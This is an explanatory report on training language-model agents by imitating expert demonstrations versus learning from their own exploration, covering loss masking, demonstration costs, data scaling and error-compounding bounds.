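# Training language-model agents through their own exploration instead of expert demonstrations

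## How an agent is trained on expert trajectories

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many turns. At each turn it receives an observation, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command line, and produces an action, such as a click or a command, which changes what it observes next. Companies build these agents to write software, operate websites and search for information. A model trained only to continue text tends to do this work poorly, so developers train it further, often starting with imitation. They record an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model, doing the task, and then train the model to produce the expert's action in each recorded situation.

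The alternative is to let the agent act for itself and learn from the results. In this self-generated exploration, the agent chooses the actions, and sometimes the tasks, that become its training data. Experts supply more than one thing, and how much of their work exploration can replace depends on what those things are.

### The agent and its environment

*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to clean a tomato and put it on the shelf next to the stove. The agent starts with this instruction and a line of text describing a kitchen with a refrigerator, a washbasin, a microwave and two shelves. It writes a short note reasoning that the refrigerator may hold a tomato, then a command to open the refrigerator. The environment, here a simulator, carries out the command and returns a list of what is inside, which is milk, a tomato,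 cheese and carrots. The agent reasons again, takes the tomato, and goes on to the washbasin and the shelf, until it finishes the task or reaches its step limit.

This alternation of thought, action and observation comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), where a thought is text that neither affects the environment nor returns an observation. The thought stays in the context, the running record the model reads before writing more, so it can shape later actions.

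Some notation helps from here on. Let $u$ be the instruction and $o_0$ the opening observation, and at turn $t$ let $h_t$ be the thought, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. The history before turn $t$ is then

$$c_t = (u, o_0, h_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The agent chooses using a policy $\pi_\theta$, which assigns a probability to every possible thought and action after a given history. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With the refrigerator open, the policy might give "take the tomato" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among taking the cheese, closing the door and everything else. The policy needs the whole history because no single observation shows the whole kitchen. Once the agent closes the refrigerator, only the history records what was inside. A trajectory $\tau$ is the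 full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the last action.

Researchers compare training methods in a handful of standard environments:

- ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a text simulator of six types of household chore, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table.
- ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), is a text simulator of 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity.
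- WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that fits a written request.
- WebArena is a set of realistic working websites, among them a shop, a forum and a platform for software projects, on which the agent carries out errands.
- SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, where the agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

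Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, put all of these except SWE-bench Verified behind a common interface, together with ten others.

When an attempt ends, the environment gives it a score, called the reward. In the tomato task, the reward is 1 if the tomato is clean and on the right shelf, and 0 otherwise. WebShop gives partial credit. Its reward is the share of the request's conditions that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that is low for the wrong type of product. One sample request is for sneakers that are black and blue, waterproof, soft-soled and under 90 dollars. A pair that lacks the soft sole but meets the other three conditions earns 3/4.

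### The imitation loss

Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, takes a trajectory recorded from an expert and adjusts $\theta$ to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(h_t, a_t \mid c_t).$$

Here $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the expert's thought and action at step $t$, and the developers average the sum over all the trajectories they have collected. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gives the expert's choice a probability of 0.9, 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, and 6.9 if it is 0.001, so the steps where the policy and the expert disagree contribute most to the loss. Each term splits into $\log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid c_t) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t, h_t)$, so the agent learns the expert's reasoning as well as the expert's commands.

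This formula does not include the reward. The loss depends only on how probable the policy makes the expert's text. If the policy puts its remaining 0.1 on another action, the loss is the same whether that action would have worked just as well, such as taking a second tomato from the counter, or would have been useless, such as taking the cheese.

During training, the history $c_t$ always comes from the expert, never from the agent's own behaviour. *Thinking with Programming Vision*, a 2025 work on models that use tools to examine images, runs no tools at this stage and replays the outputs stored when the dataset was made. This saves compute and makes training repeatable. However, if the policy favours opening the microwave where the expert opened the refrigerator, the next observation in the context is still the inside of the refrigerator.

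### Which tokens count

A language model reads and writes tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. To the training program the tomato attempt is therefore one long string of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and alongside it runs a string of ones and zeros, the loss mask $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

For the opening of the tomato task the mask looks like this:

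| Part of the recorded attempt | Where it came from | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to clean and shelve a tomato | task designer | 0 |
| Description of the kitchen | environment | 0 |
| Reasoning that the refrigerator may hold a tomato | expert | 1 |
| Command to open the refrigerator | expert | 1 |
| List of what is inside | environment | 0 |
| Reasoning that the tomato needs washing | expert | 1 |
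| Command to take the tomato | expert | 1 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends training on the tokens that the model has to choose and masking whatever the environment produces. A list of a refrigerator's contents, for example, is masked because the agent will never have to write it. The mask sets the weight of these tokens in the loss to zero. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents on physics problems in this way, distinguishes this loss mask from the attention mask, which controls what the model can read. The model can still read the list, which affects how probable it makes the command that follows, but it isn't trained to write such lists.

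This is a convention, and researchers have applied the loss to both fewer and more tokens. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) apply the imitation loss only to the action tokens and add a penalty that keeps the reasoning close to the original model's. They argue that capable models mostly fail through small missteps in action, such as repeating a command that has already failed. Their 120-billion-parameter model rose from 60.7 to 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, but the mask does not account for all of the gain. They also changed how training handles the rounding of weights at release, and a version with the same loss but ordinary rounding lost most of the improvement.

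In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained on the observations too, which made up about 45% of the tokens in their 50,000 trajectories. The small fine-tuning experiment in the ReAct paper had also done this. After imitation alone, the change made almost no difference to a 4-billion-parameter model, which solved 4.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in a single attempt, against 4.5% with the usual mask. After further training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt against others at the same task, the model solved 7.2%, against 5.6% with the mask. An 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way did slightly worse on single attempts than its masked counterpart, but it solved more tasks at least once in sixteen tries, 27.0% against 23.6%. The usual mask therefore seems harmless for an agent that will only ever imitate, but it is less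 clearly right for one that will go on to learn from its own attempts.

### Where expert trajectories come from

People are the obvious source of expert trajectories. For WebShop, Yao, Chen and colleagues collected more than 1,600 demonstrations from 13 workers recruited through qualification tests. Even the seven best workers, whom they class as experts, bought a fully matching product only 59.6% of the time. Written reasoning is harder to collect than clicks. The ReAct team wanted reasoning before each action, found it hard to annotate by hand at scale, and instead used 3,000 trajectories with correct answers that a large model had generated.

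In a simulator, a script can serve as the expert. Shridhar and colleagues wrote one for ALFWorld that breaks a chore into subgoals (find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, and so on) and executes them in order. Wang and colleagues wrote 30 scripts for ScienceWorld and acknowledge that each follows one canonical solution. For example, the script for boiling water uses the stove, although the simulator would also allow a campfire. Scripts also produce no reasoning, so when Xi and colleagues wanted ScienceWorld trajectories with thoughts, they had GPT-4-Turbo write thoughts to fit the scripted actions. An agent trained on these trajectories learns from plausible explanations that were added after the script had determined the actions.

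The third source, a stronger language model, has become the usual one. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant pattern as a strong teacher that acts and a student that imitates. This pattern emerged in 2023. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on 500 successful attempts by GPT-4 at questions that require several searches. The share of exact answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, rose from 14.8% to 26.2%, while GPT-4, prompted to work in the same format, got 42.0%. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,866 trajectories, nearly all from GPT-4, covering six kinds of task. They mixed these with ordinary conversations because training on agent data alone made the model worse at unfamiliar tasks.

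A model that serves as the expert often fails, so developers keep only its successful attempts. In ALFWorld, Zeng and colleagues started from 954 tasks and kept 336 trajectories. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered trajectories scored 1.96 on the kinds of task in the training set and 0.65 on others, compared with 1.34 and 0.47 without the filter. Mangannavar and colleagues filter trajectories with a program that checks whether a plan is valid. They stress that this verifier never enters the loss; it is used only to select which trajectories the student is trained on. Filtering therefore gives an imitator some information about reward, but only about how attempts end. A successful trajectory can still contain a pointless detour, and the loss trains the student to imitate that detour as closely as the rest.

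### Showing the right action and judging the agent's action

Discussions of agent training switch between two meanings of "step-by-step supervision". In imitation, it means that the expert provides the action to take in each situation in the data. It can also mean that the agent acts and a person or an automated system marks each of its steps as good or bad, which is usually called process supervision.

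Kaur and colleagues train an agent on expert trajectories and then score its individual steps, because a run that succeeds in ten steps may have wasted six of them. To score a step without human judges, they let the agent continue from that point to the end several times and use the results to estimate how promising the position was.

Showing an agent what to do requires an expert who can do the task, and it covers only the situations the expert encountered. Judging the agent's steps requires the ability to tell a good step from a bad one, which may be easier or harder than doing the task, and it applies to whatever the agent did. If the agent looks for the tomato in the microwave, a judge can mark that as a mistake or as a reasonable guess, but demonstrations in which the expert always went to the refrigerator provide no information about that step. So when researchers describe a method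 as free of step-by-step supervision, it matters whether they removed the demonstrations or the judgments.

### Learning from reward instead

Reinforcement learning in its plainest form removes both. The agent attempts the task itself, the environment scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. The goal is a policy that maximises the expected reward,

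$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(\tau)\big],$$

and the subscript marks the break with imitation: the trajectories come from the policy in training, so they include its own mistakes and what followed from them. In exchange the method needs a trustworthy reward and an agent that sometimes earns one. If the tomato never once reaches the shelf, every attempt scores 0 and training has nothing to prefer.

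The case for training agents through their own exploration rests on two objections to imitating experts, which Xi and colleagues raise in the AgentGym paper. Imitation requires skilled annotators and a lot of money, so it is hard to scale. It also leaves the environment mostly unexplored, which may limit how well the agent performs, adapts and generalises.

The first complaint is weaker when the expert is a model, because collecting trajectories then depends less on annotators' time. In the larger of the two trajectory collections that Xi and colleagues assembled, models supplied 1,920 of the 2,420 ALFWorld trajectories. But this works only where a model is good enough at the task. Even GPT-4-Turbo scored only about 14 out of 100 in ScienceWorld, so they used the scripts there instead.

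The complaint about exploration still applies after the change of expert, though it is a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues made their search tool return a random result half the time. Prompted GPT-3.5 lost 28% of its score, while GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on GPT-4's trajectories lost only 5%, possibly because those trajectories already contained bad searches and recoveries from them. A student can learn something about handling mistakes from an expert that makes them, but a weaker student will also get into trouble in places where GPT-4 never did.

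## What demonstrations cost and how far more of them help

A developer can collect more demonstrations to cover situations missing from the earlier ones. This works as long as the next demonstration is affordable and still improves the agent. The expert's skill also limits the agent, because an agent that copied the expert perfectly would only be as good as the expert.

### What people charge

According to *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks that people carried out on websites, contains 2,350 tasks averaging 7.3 steps. The paper's own collection, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. Collecting AgentNet took 634 part-time annotators six months. Some were students, some worked for annotation companies, and 294 came from the crowd-work site Prolific, where each contributed about four tasks.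 The annotators chose tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites and did them on their own computers while a program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard.

The annotators completed about ten tasks an hour, and the work cost about $20,000, or 88 cents per trajectory and roughly nine dollars per hour. Wang and colleagues also saved effort by accepting imperfect demonstrations. They used a language model to look for mistaken or redundant steps afterwards, and they skipped those steps in training.

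These recordings included no reasoning, so the team paid another 60 cents per task for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write some. This brought the total to about $32,000. The reasoning seems to have been worth the money. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, a model fine-tuned on 27,000 trajectories without it solved 4.4%. The full training recipe, which included the reasoning but also changed how the model sees its history and what other data it trains on, reached 18.5%.

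AgentNet's price is for demonstrations of work that most computer users can do. By an automated count, only 12.9% of its tasks need professional knowledge. Wang and colleagues also concede that their annotators may not know the most efficient way to do a task. *CUA-Suite* (2026), which offers about 10,000 expert-recorded tasks in 87 professional applications, calls the scarcity of good demonstrations in specialised fields the bottleneck.

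Specialists charge far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported in October 2026 that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) puts the pay for professionals on platforms such as Mercor at $100 an hour or more. But AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists advertised rates on 4 December 2026 for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents that range from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

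These rates don't convert directly into a price per trajectory, because the same people also grade model outputs. But if a lawyer on $400 an hour spent three hours demonstrating a contract review, that trajectory would cost $1,200, more than a thousand times the AgentNet price. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), expects demand for specialised knowledge to grow as models improve. Foody has an obvious interest in saying so, but investors had just put $750 million into the company at a valuation of $20 billion.

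### When a model is the expert

In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) built FaraGen, a pipeline that produces web demonstrations without annotators. One model proposes a task, such as booking two cinema tickets. A second plans how to do it and directs a third, which operates the browser. Three checks, each by a prompted model, then decide whether the attempt succeeded. The successful attempts become training data for Fara-7B, a 7-billion-parameter student model.

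The table compares the cost of FaraGen with the costs of AgentNet and AgentTrek. Like FaraGen, AgentTrek was generated by models, and *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) reports its API bill. The last column shows the cost per trajectory divided by the average trajectory length.

| Collection | Expert | Steps per trajectory | Cost per trajectory | Cost per step |
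|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet, actions only | people | 18.6 | $0.88 | $0.05 |
| AgentNet, with reasoning added | people and a model | 18.6 | $1.41 | $0.08 |
| AgentTrek | models | 12.1 | $0.55 | $0.05 |
| FaraGen, sample of 600 | models | about 19 | $0.59 to $1.08 | $0.03 to $0.06 |

For ordinary computer work, using a model is hardly cheaper than hiring a part-time annotator, but it is faster and requires no recruitment. FaraGen could complete 600 attempts an hour on 40 machines running four browsers each, though many of these attempts failed the checks. The final training set has 145,603 trajectories, more than six times as many as AgentNet, although they average only 6.9 steps. A model would save much more money on specialist work, if it could do that work well enough to replace the expert.

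The table leaves out the cost of building environments, which AgentNet and FaraGen avoided by using people's own computers and live websites. The method in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* needs no human demonstrations, but adapting an agent to an unfamiliar application still costs about $38 in API fees and takes 47 hours on three high-end GPUs.

### What the student inherits from its teacher

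A model serving as the expert can demonstrate only what it can do, and someone still has to decide what it should attempt. About 67% of Fara-7B's training tasks came from an agent that made up tasks while browsing randomly chosen websites, and these tended to be easy. Another 28% came from web addresses that the developers had picked to teach particular skills, such as shopping or booking travel. Without screening, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible to carry out or to check, such as making a phone call.

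The teacher's failures skew the collection further towards easy tasks. In the larger group of exploration tasks, which took about five actions each, 43% of attempts passed the checks. For flight bookings, which took about 21 actions, only 3% passed. Running the browsers through a commercial hosting service raised the flight figure to 11%, so part of the problem was technical. The training set still had about 100,000 trajectories from exploration and fewer than 3,000 flight bookings. The estimate of about a dollar per trajectory may be too low for flights, since each usable booking takes many discarded attempts.

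The checks make mistakes. Awadallah and colleagues found that they approved 16.7% of the attempts that people judged to be failures and rejected 18.4% of the successes. These errors do the most damage on tasks where the teacher rarely succeeds. If it actually succeeds in 10 out of 100 finished attempts, checks with those error rates would approve about 8 of the 10 successes and 15 of the 90 failures, so the student would mostly be copying failures. The rates are averages over many kinds of task, so the real mixture for hard tasks could be better or worse.

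The pipeline also ended demonstrations before any step that would commit a user to something, such as paying, unless a simulated user gave permission to continue. Awadallah and colleagues warn that Fara-7B may therefore behave unexpectedly past these points.

### How success grows with the number of demonstrations

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of quantity by training the same model on random samples of their data. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu trajectories raised its average score on three benchmarks by 72%. Going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS trajectories raised it by 125%. If success $S$ grows as a power of the number of trajectories $N$, so that $S \approx cN^{\beta}$, the exponent follows from any two points:

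$$\beta = \frac{\ln(S_2/S_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}.$$

This gives 0.45 for Ubuntu and 0.53 for Windows and macOS. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied success by about 1.4, and doubling success would take roughly four times as many demonstrations. The estimate is rough, and the curve must eventually flatten because success cannot exceed 100%. Still, a team with an 18% success rate might reasonably buy more data, while a team at 70% might look for another way to improve.

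The variety of demonstrations matters as well as their number. Windows and macOS demonstrations improved results on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, although Ubuntu demonstrations helped more. Awadallah and colleagues saw large gains when they went from 1% to 10% of their 1.8 million training samples, and again when they used all of them, with no sign of a plateau. Other work has found that imitation levels off on software tasks. An agent that also trains on the consequences of its own actions can match plain imitation with a fraction of the demonstrations.

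### ZeroHero: demonstrations, then practice

The models in these experiments had absorbed a great deal of text and many images before they saw a single demonstration, which makes it hard to tell how much the demonstrations taught them. Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, start from random weights instead. Their agents have 5, 10 or 50 million parameters, at least a hundred times fewer than Fara-7B, and they learn both English and the task from an expert's successful trajectories. The experiments use three environments, each with its own expert:

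- Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, writes a short reason and acts. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is the expert.
- WebShop appears in a reduced version with 1,000 products. The expert is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reinforcement learning had already trained on this shopping task.
- ALFWorld-Dialogue hides part of the chore, for example where an object should go. The agent can ask up to eight questions, which another model answers. A 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, prompted to ask before guessing, is the expert.

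For each environment, Sorokin and colleagues trained all three model sizes on a small set of demonstrations, then repeated the training with sets that doubled in size. The smallest sets held roughly 1,200 to 2,200 recorded decisions, and the largest held 85,074 for Crafter, 42,579 for WebShop and 63,379 for ALFWorld-Dialogue. They then took agents trained on a quarter to about half of the full data and trained them further through their own exploration.

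The practice stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. A second network predicts the reward, and training makes responses more likely if they earn more than predicted. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too abruptly. A variant called reasoning alignment also penalises the agent for drifting from the language it learned by imitation, and periodically returns to the expert's responses, so it still depends on the expert.

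| | Crafter, achievements | WebShop, success | ALFWorld-Dialogue, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, smallest set | 3.1 to 3.5 | 0.8 to 3.4% | 3.7 to 9.7% |
| Imitation, largest set | 8.6 to 8.7 | 49.6 to 58.0% | 41.0 to 67.2% |
| After PPO | 14.3 | 50.0% | 74.4% |
| After PPO with reasoning alignment | 15.4 | 67.2% | no test figure |
| Expert | 12 | 70% | 67.9% |

The gain from each doubling of the data varied widely. In ALFWorld-Dialogue, the 10-million-parameter agent solved 5.2% of tasks with the smallest set, 7.5% with 8,020 decisions, and 67.2% with the full 63,379. The results from the smaller sets were therefore a poor guide to whether more data would help. More parameters did not reliably help either. The 50-million-parameter agent solved only 41.0% of tasks with the full data, and in Crafter all three model sizes finished almost level.

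Imitation alone didn't beat the expert in any of the three environments. It came within a point in ALFWorld-Dialogue and fell well short in the other two. After further practice, the agent beat the expert in Crafter and ALFWorld-Dialogue. In Crafter, this took 4 to 6 million steps of the agent's own play, compared with the 20,949 expert decisions it had started from. Running that many steps is reasonable in a fast simulator but a poor choice when each step means waiting for a live website.

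In WebShop, the agent reached 67.2% with reasoning alignment, and without it scored further below the expert's 70%. One likely reason it fell short is that this expert had already been trained on the task with reinforcement learning, whereas the other two experts, which the students surpassed, were general models given prompts. The WebShop expert was also given a list of permitted actions that the student was not.

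The ALFWorld-Dialogue result is the firmest of the three because it comes from 134 unseen tasks and three training runs. The Crafter and WebShop scores were measured during training, and such scores can overstate test performance. In ALFWorld-Dialogue, PPO scored 93.3% on the 60 tasks used to track its progress but 74.4% on the test. Reasoning alignment, which continues the expert's guidance, lowered the progress score to 83.3%, but it did preserve the agent's language in Crafter. After long training with plain PPO, 72% of sampled Crafter responses repeated the marker that announces an action, compared with 3% with alignment, although the runs differed in length.

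In a final experiment, a 12.6-million-parameter agent received the Crafter screen as an image. After training to imitate about 4.4 million expert decisions, it reached 8.96 achievements. Training on 50 million of its own decisions, with reasoning alignment, raised that to 18.48, and a billion raised it to 19.19. Sorokin and colleagues cite a published score of 16.90 for GPT-6 Astra playing from text, under a different test procedure. Most of the gain from practice came in the first 50 million decisions, so self-generated data also has diminishing returns.

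### Whether an imitator can pass its expert

The imitation loss is smallest when the student gives every action the same probability as the expert. Such a student would earn the expert's average reward, $\mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta) = \mathcal{J}(\pi_E)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. More data brings the student closer to the expert's policy but doesn't change the average reward that policy earns.

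Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot go beyond them across many important subjects. They expect developers to run out of the high-quality data that can still improve a strong agent. Human data also doesn't include theorems that nobody has yet proved. Generating demonstrations with a fixed procedure only postpones the problem, because a strong enough agent will outgrow the procedure. They conclude that the data must come from the agent's own interaction, so that the data improves as the agent does.

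Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Silver has since founded a company based on this view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company uses no pretraining and no human data.

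In their essay, Silver and Sutton use the phrase "impenetrable ceiling" to describe the limit set by rewards that come from a person judging an action before its consequences are known, not a limit set by demonstrations. An agent trained on such rewards can't discover a strategy that the judge fails to appreciate, so replacing demonstrations with human ratings would still leave a ceiling. They propose rewards measured in the world instead, such as a student's exam result for a language tutor. People can still choose what to measure, and Silver and Sutton allow that a little human data may support a great deal of learning from experience.

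The argument is strongest for an agent that already matches the best experts, and most language-model agents that learn by imitation are nowhere near that. For them, developers can raise the level of the demonstrations above the level of the demonstrator. Filtering does this. With a reward of 1 or 0, keeping only the successes changes the distribution that the student copies from $\pi_E(\tau)$ to

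$$p(\tau \mid r=1) = \frac{\pi_E(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{\mathcal{J}(\pi_E)}.$$

Here $\pi_E(\tau)$ is the probability that the expert produces trajectory $\tau$. If the expert completes a chore in 30% of attempts, filtering leaves only demonstrations that complete it, so a student that copied them perfectly would always succeed in a predictable environment. A student can also improve on careless experts by always taking its most probable action. An expert that picks the right action 90% of the time, and fails after any mistake, finishes a ten-step task in $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of attempts. If the mistakes are scattered, the student's most probable action is the right one at every step.

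Recent evidence suggests that this works outside the arithmetic. Mangannavar and colleagues trained a small model to choose which of 21 repair programs to run on a faulty plan, using only trajectories that ended in a valid plan. Across 11 planning domains, it matched or exceeded GPT-5-mini, the model whose choices it had copied, and cut the cost of those choices from 18 cents to 0.4 cents per task. The team started with about 200 approved trajectories and expanded them to about 5,000 by rewording the tasks and renaming objects. However, fixed rules handled three of the easiest choices, and picking from 21 options is a much narrower job than operating a computer.

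Combining demonstrations from several experts can also improve an agent. The largest OpenCUA model learned from people's actions, reasoning written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 8,000 trajectories from a system built on OpenAI's o3. It solved 45.0% of OSWorld, slightly more than Claude 4 Sonnet, which is newer than the model that wrote its reasoning. Fara-7B also beat an agent built only on GPT-4o on three of four web benchmarks, but it lost to agents built on o3 and GPT-5 on all four. Automatic scoring somewhat overstates Fara-7B's performance. On WebVoyager, one of the four benchmarks, human graders measured a 62% success rate, compared with 73.5% from the model that did the official grading.

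Fara-7B also outscored UI-TARS-1.5-7B on all four benchmarks, including WebVoyager, where it scored 73.5% to UI-TARS's 66.4%. Both agents were trained from the same base model, but UI-TARS was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, while Fara-7B learned only by imitating demonstrations. Awadallah and colleagues did not control for differences in training data, so the comparison doesn't establish which approach is better. It does show that an agent trained with reinforcement learning doesn't always outperform one trained on a large, well-filtered set of demonstrations.

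Filtering and pooling can't help with tasks that every expert fails, because there are no successful trajectories to keep, however many attempts the developers pay for. Rewording the tasks that experts did solve adds no new solutions either. Short of that limit, imitators can solve more tasks than a single attempt shows. One OpenCUA model solved 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt of up to 50 steps, but 39.2% at least once in sixteen attempts. For about a fifth of the benchmark, the agent could therefore already produce a success to learn from, if something could distinguish it from the failures.

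## Why small errors grow and what an imitator never sees

An imitator can copy almost every recorded step correctly and still fail many of its tasks. Its training loss depends on its choices in situations the expert reached, but once it acts alone, it has to choose in situations its own actions led to.

Suppose the tomato agent opens the microwave where the expert always opened the refrigerator. Its history now includes an open microwave, which appears in no demonstration, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong. Another wrong choice takes it further from anything in the data. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the trained agent meets is called covariate shift.

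Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes an example from a racing video game. A person drives around the track while a program records screenshots and steering angles, and a simple model learns to predict the angle from the screenshot. It predicts almost as well on recordings it wasn't trained on, so it has not just memorised the data. But when it drives, it fails three or four times per lap, and more recordings of the same kind don't fix this. Small steering errors carry the car towards the edge of the road, where the person almost never drove.

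### How the loss grows with the length of the task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each worth a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the agent's average error rate in the expert's situations, that is, how often it would choose a different action there. Then

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_E) - \mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta) \le T^2 \varepsilon.$$

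Until its first mistake, the agent is in situations that the expert also reaches, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ applies, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake, there is no guarantee about what the agent does, but it can lose at most $T$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch a version that counts only the steps remaining after the mistake. If the agent errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and is lost from then on, its expected loss is

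$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2 \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}.$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, the agent loses an average of 0.46 steps' worth of reward in a 30-step task and 1.8 in a 60-step task. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss.

The growth can be much slower if the agent has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a bound of $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in those situations. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over $T$ steps the agent makes $T\varepsilon$ wrong choices on average, and each adds at most $u$.

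If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. For example, closing a door that the agent opened by mistake takes one step. But if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file, even the expert may be unable to complete the task, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before. Achieving a low error rate in the situations the agent reaches also requires someone to supply the right actions there. In DAgger, the paper's method, the expert supplies them.

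### A 2% error rate over a long task

Most of the agents in this report receive one reward for the whole attempt, so they can lose at most 1, and the first bound shrinks from $T^2\varepsilon$ to $T\varepsilon$. The loss can still be severe on long tasks. If each step goes wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of a run without errors is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. At 2% per step, this is about 55% over 30 steps and 20% over 80.

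*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half. For an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, that length is $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 34 steps at a 2% error rate and 69 at 1%. Improving accuracy per step from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the length of task the agent can manage, even though the gain looks small on a test of single actions.

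This arithmetic assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself, and neither assumption holds exactly. Sinha and colleagues tested the first by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached. They then gave the models one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with sequences containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. The task is artificial, and the models weren't trained to imitate an expert on it, but the results are direct evidence that a model's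 own errors can raise its later error rate.

An agent can limit the harm from its errors by correcting some of them. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) used a strong model to look for mistakes made by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent on two tool-use benchmarks. The strong model found errors in about 19% of the agent's steps, and the agent later corrected about 19% of those errors. The last column of the table applies that correction rate to an agent with a 2% error rate, assuming that a corrected error does no lasting harm.

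| Steps in the task | 2% errors, no recovery | 1% errors, no recovery | 2% errors, 19% of them corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 74% | 61% |
| 80 | 20% | 45% | 27% |

Halving the error rate would help this agent more than its existing ability to recover does. But the balance depends on the environment. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents often miss their own mistakes but recover anyway because the environment gives them detailed feedback. Agents that operate a computer's screen notice their mistakes but stay stuck because they lack such feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law. Its evidence suggests that runs either go well or go badly wrong, and there is no reliable way yet to predict which.

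### A bound that does not depend on length

The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate and does not specify how many demonstrations an agent needs to reach it. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example in which the loss grows with $T^2$, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an imitator in that environment matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore count demonstrations instead. Let $n$ be the number of expert trajectories, $R$ the largest possible total reward, and $\Pi$ the set of policies that training can choose from, which contains the expert's policy. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, imitation with the log loss gives

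$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_E) - \mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

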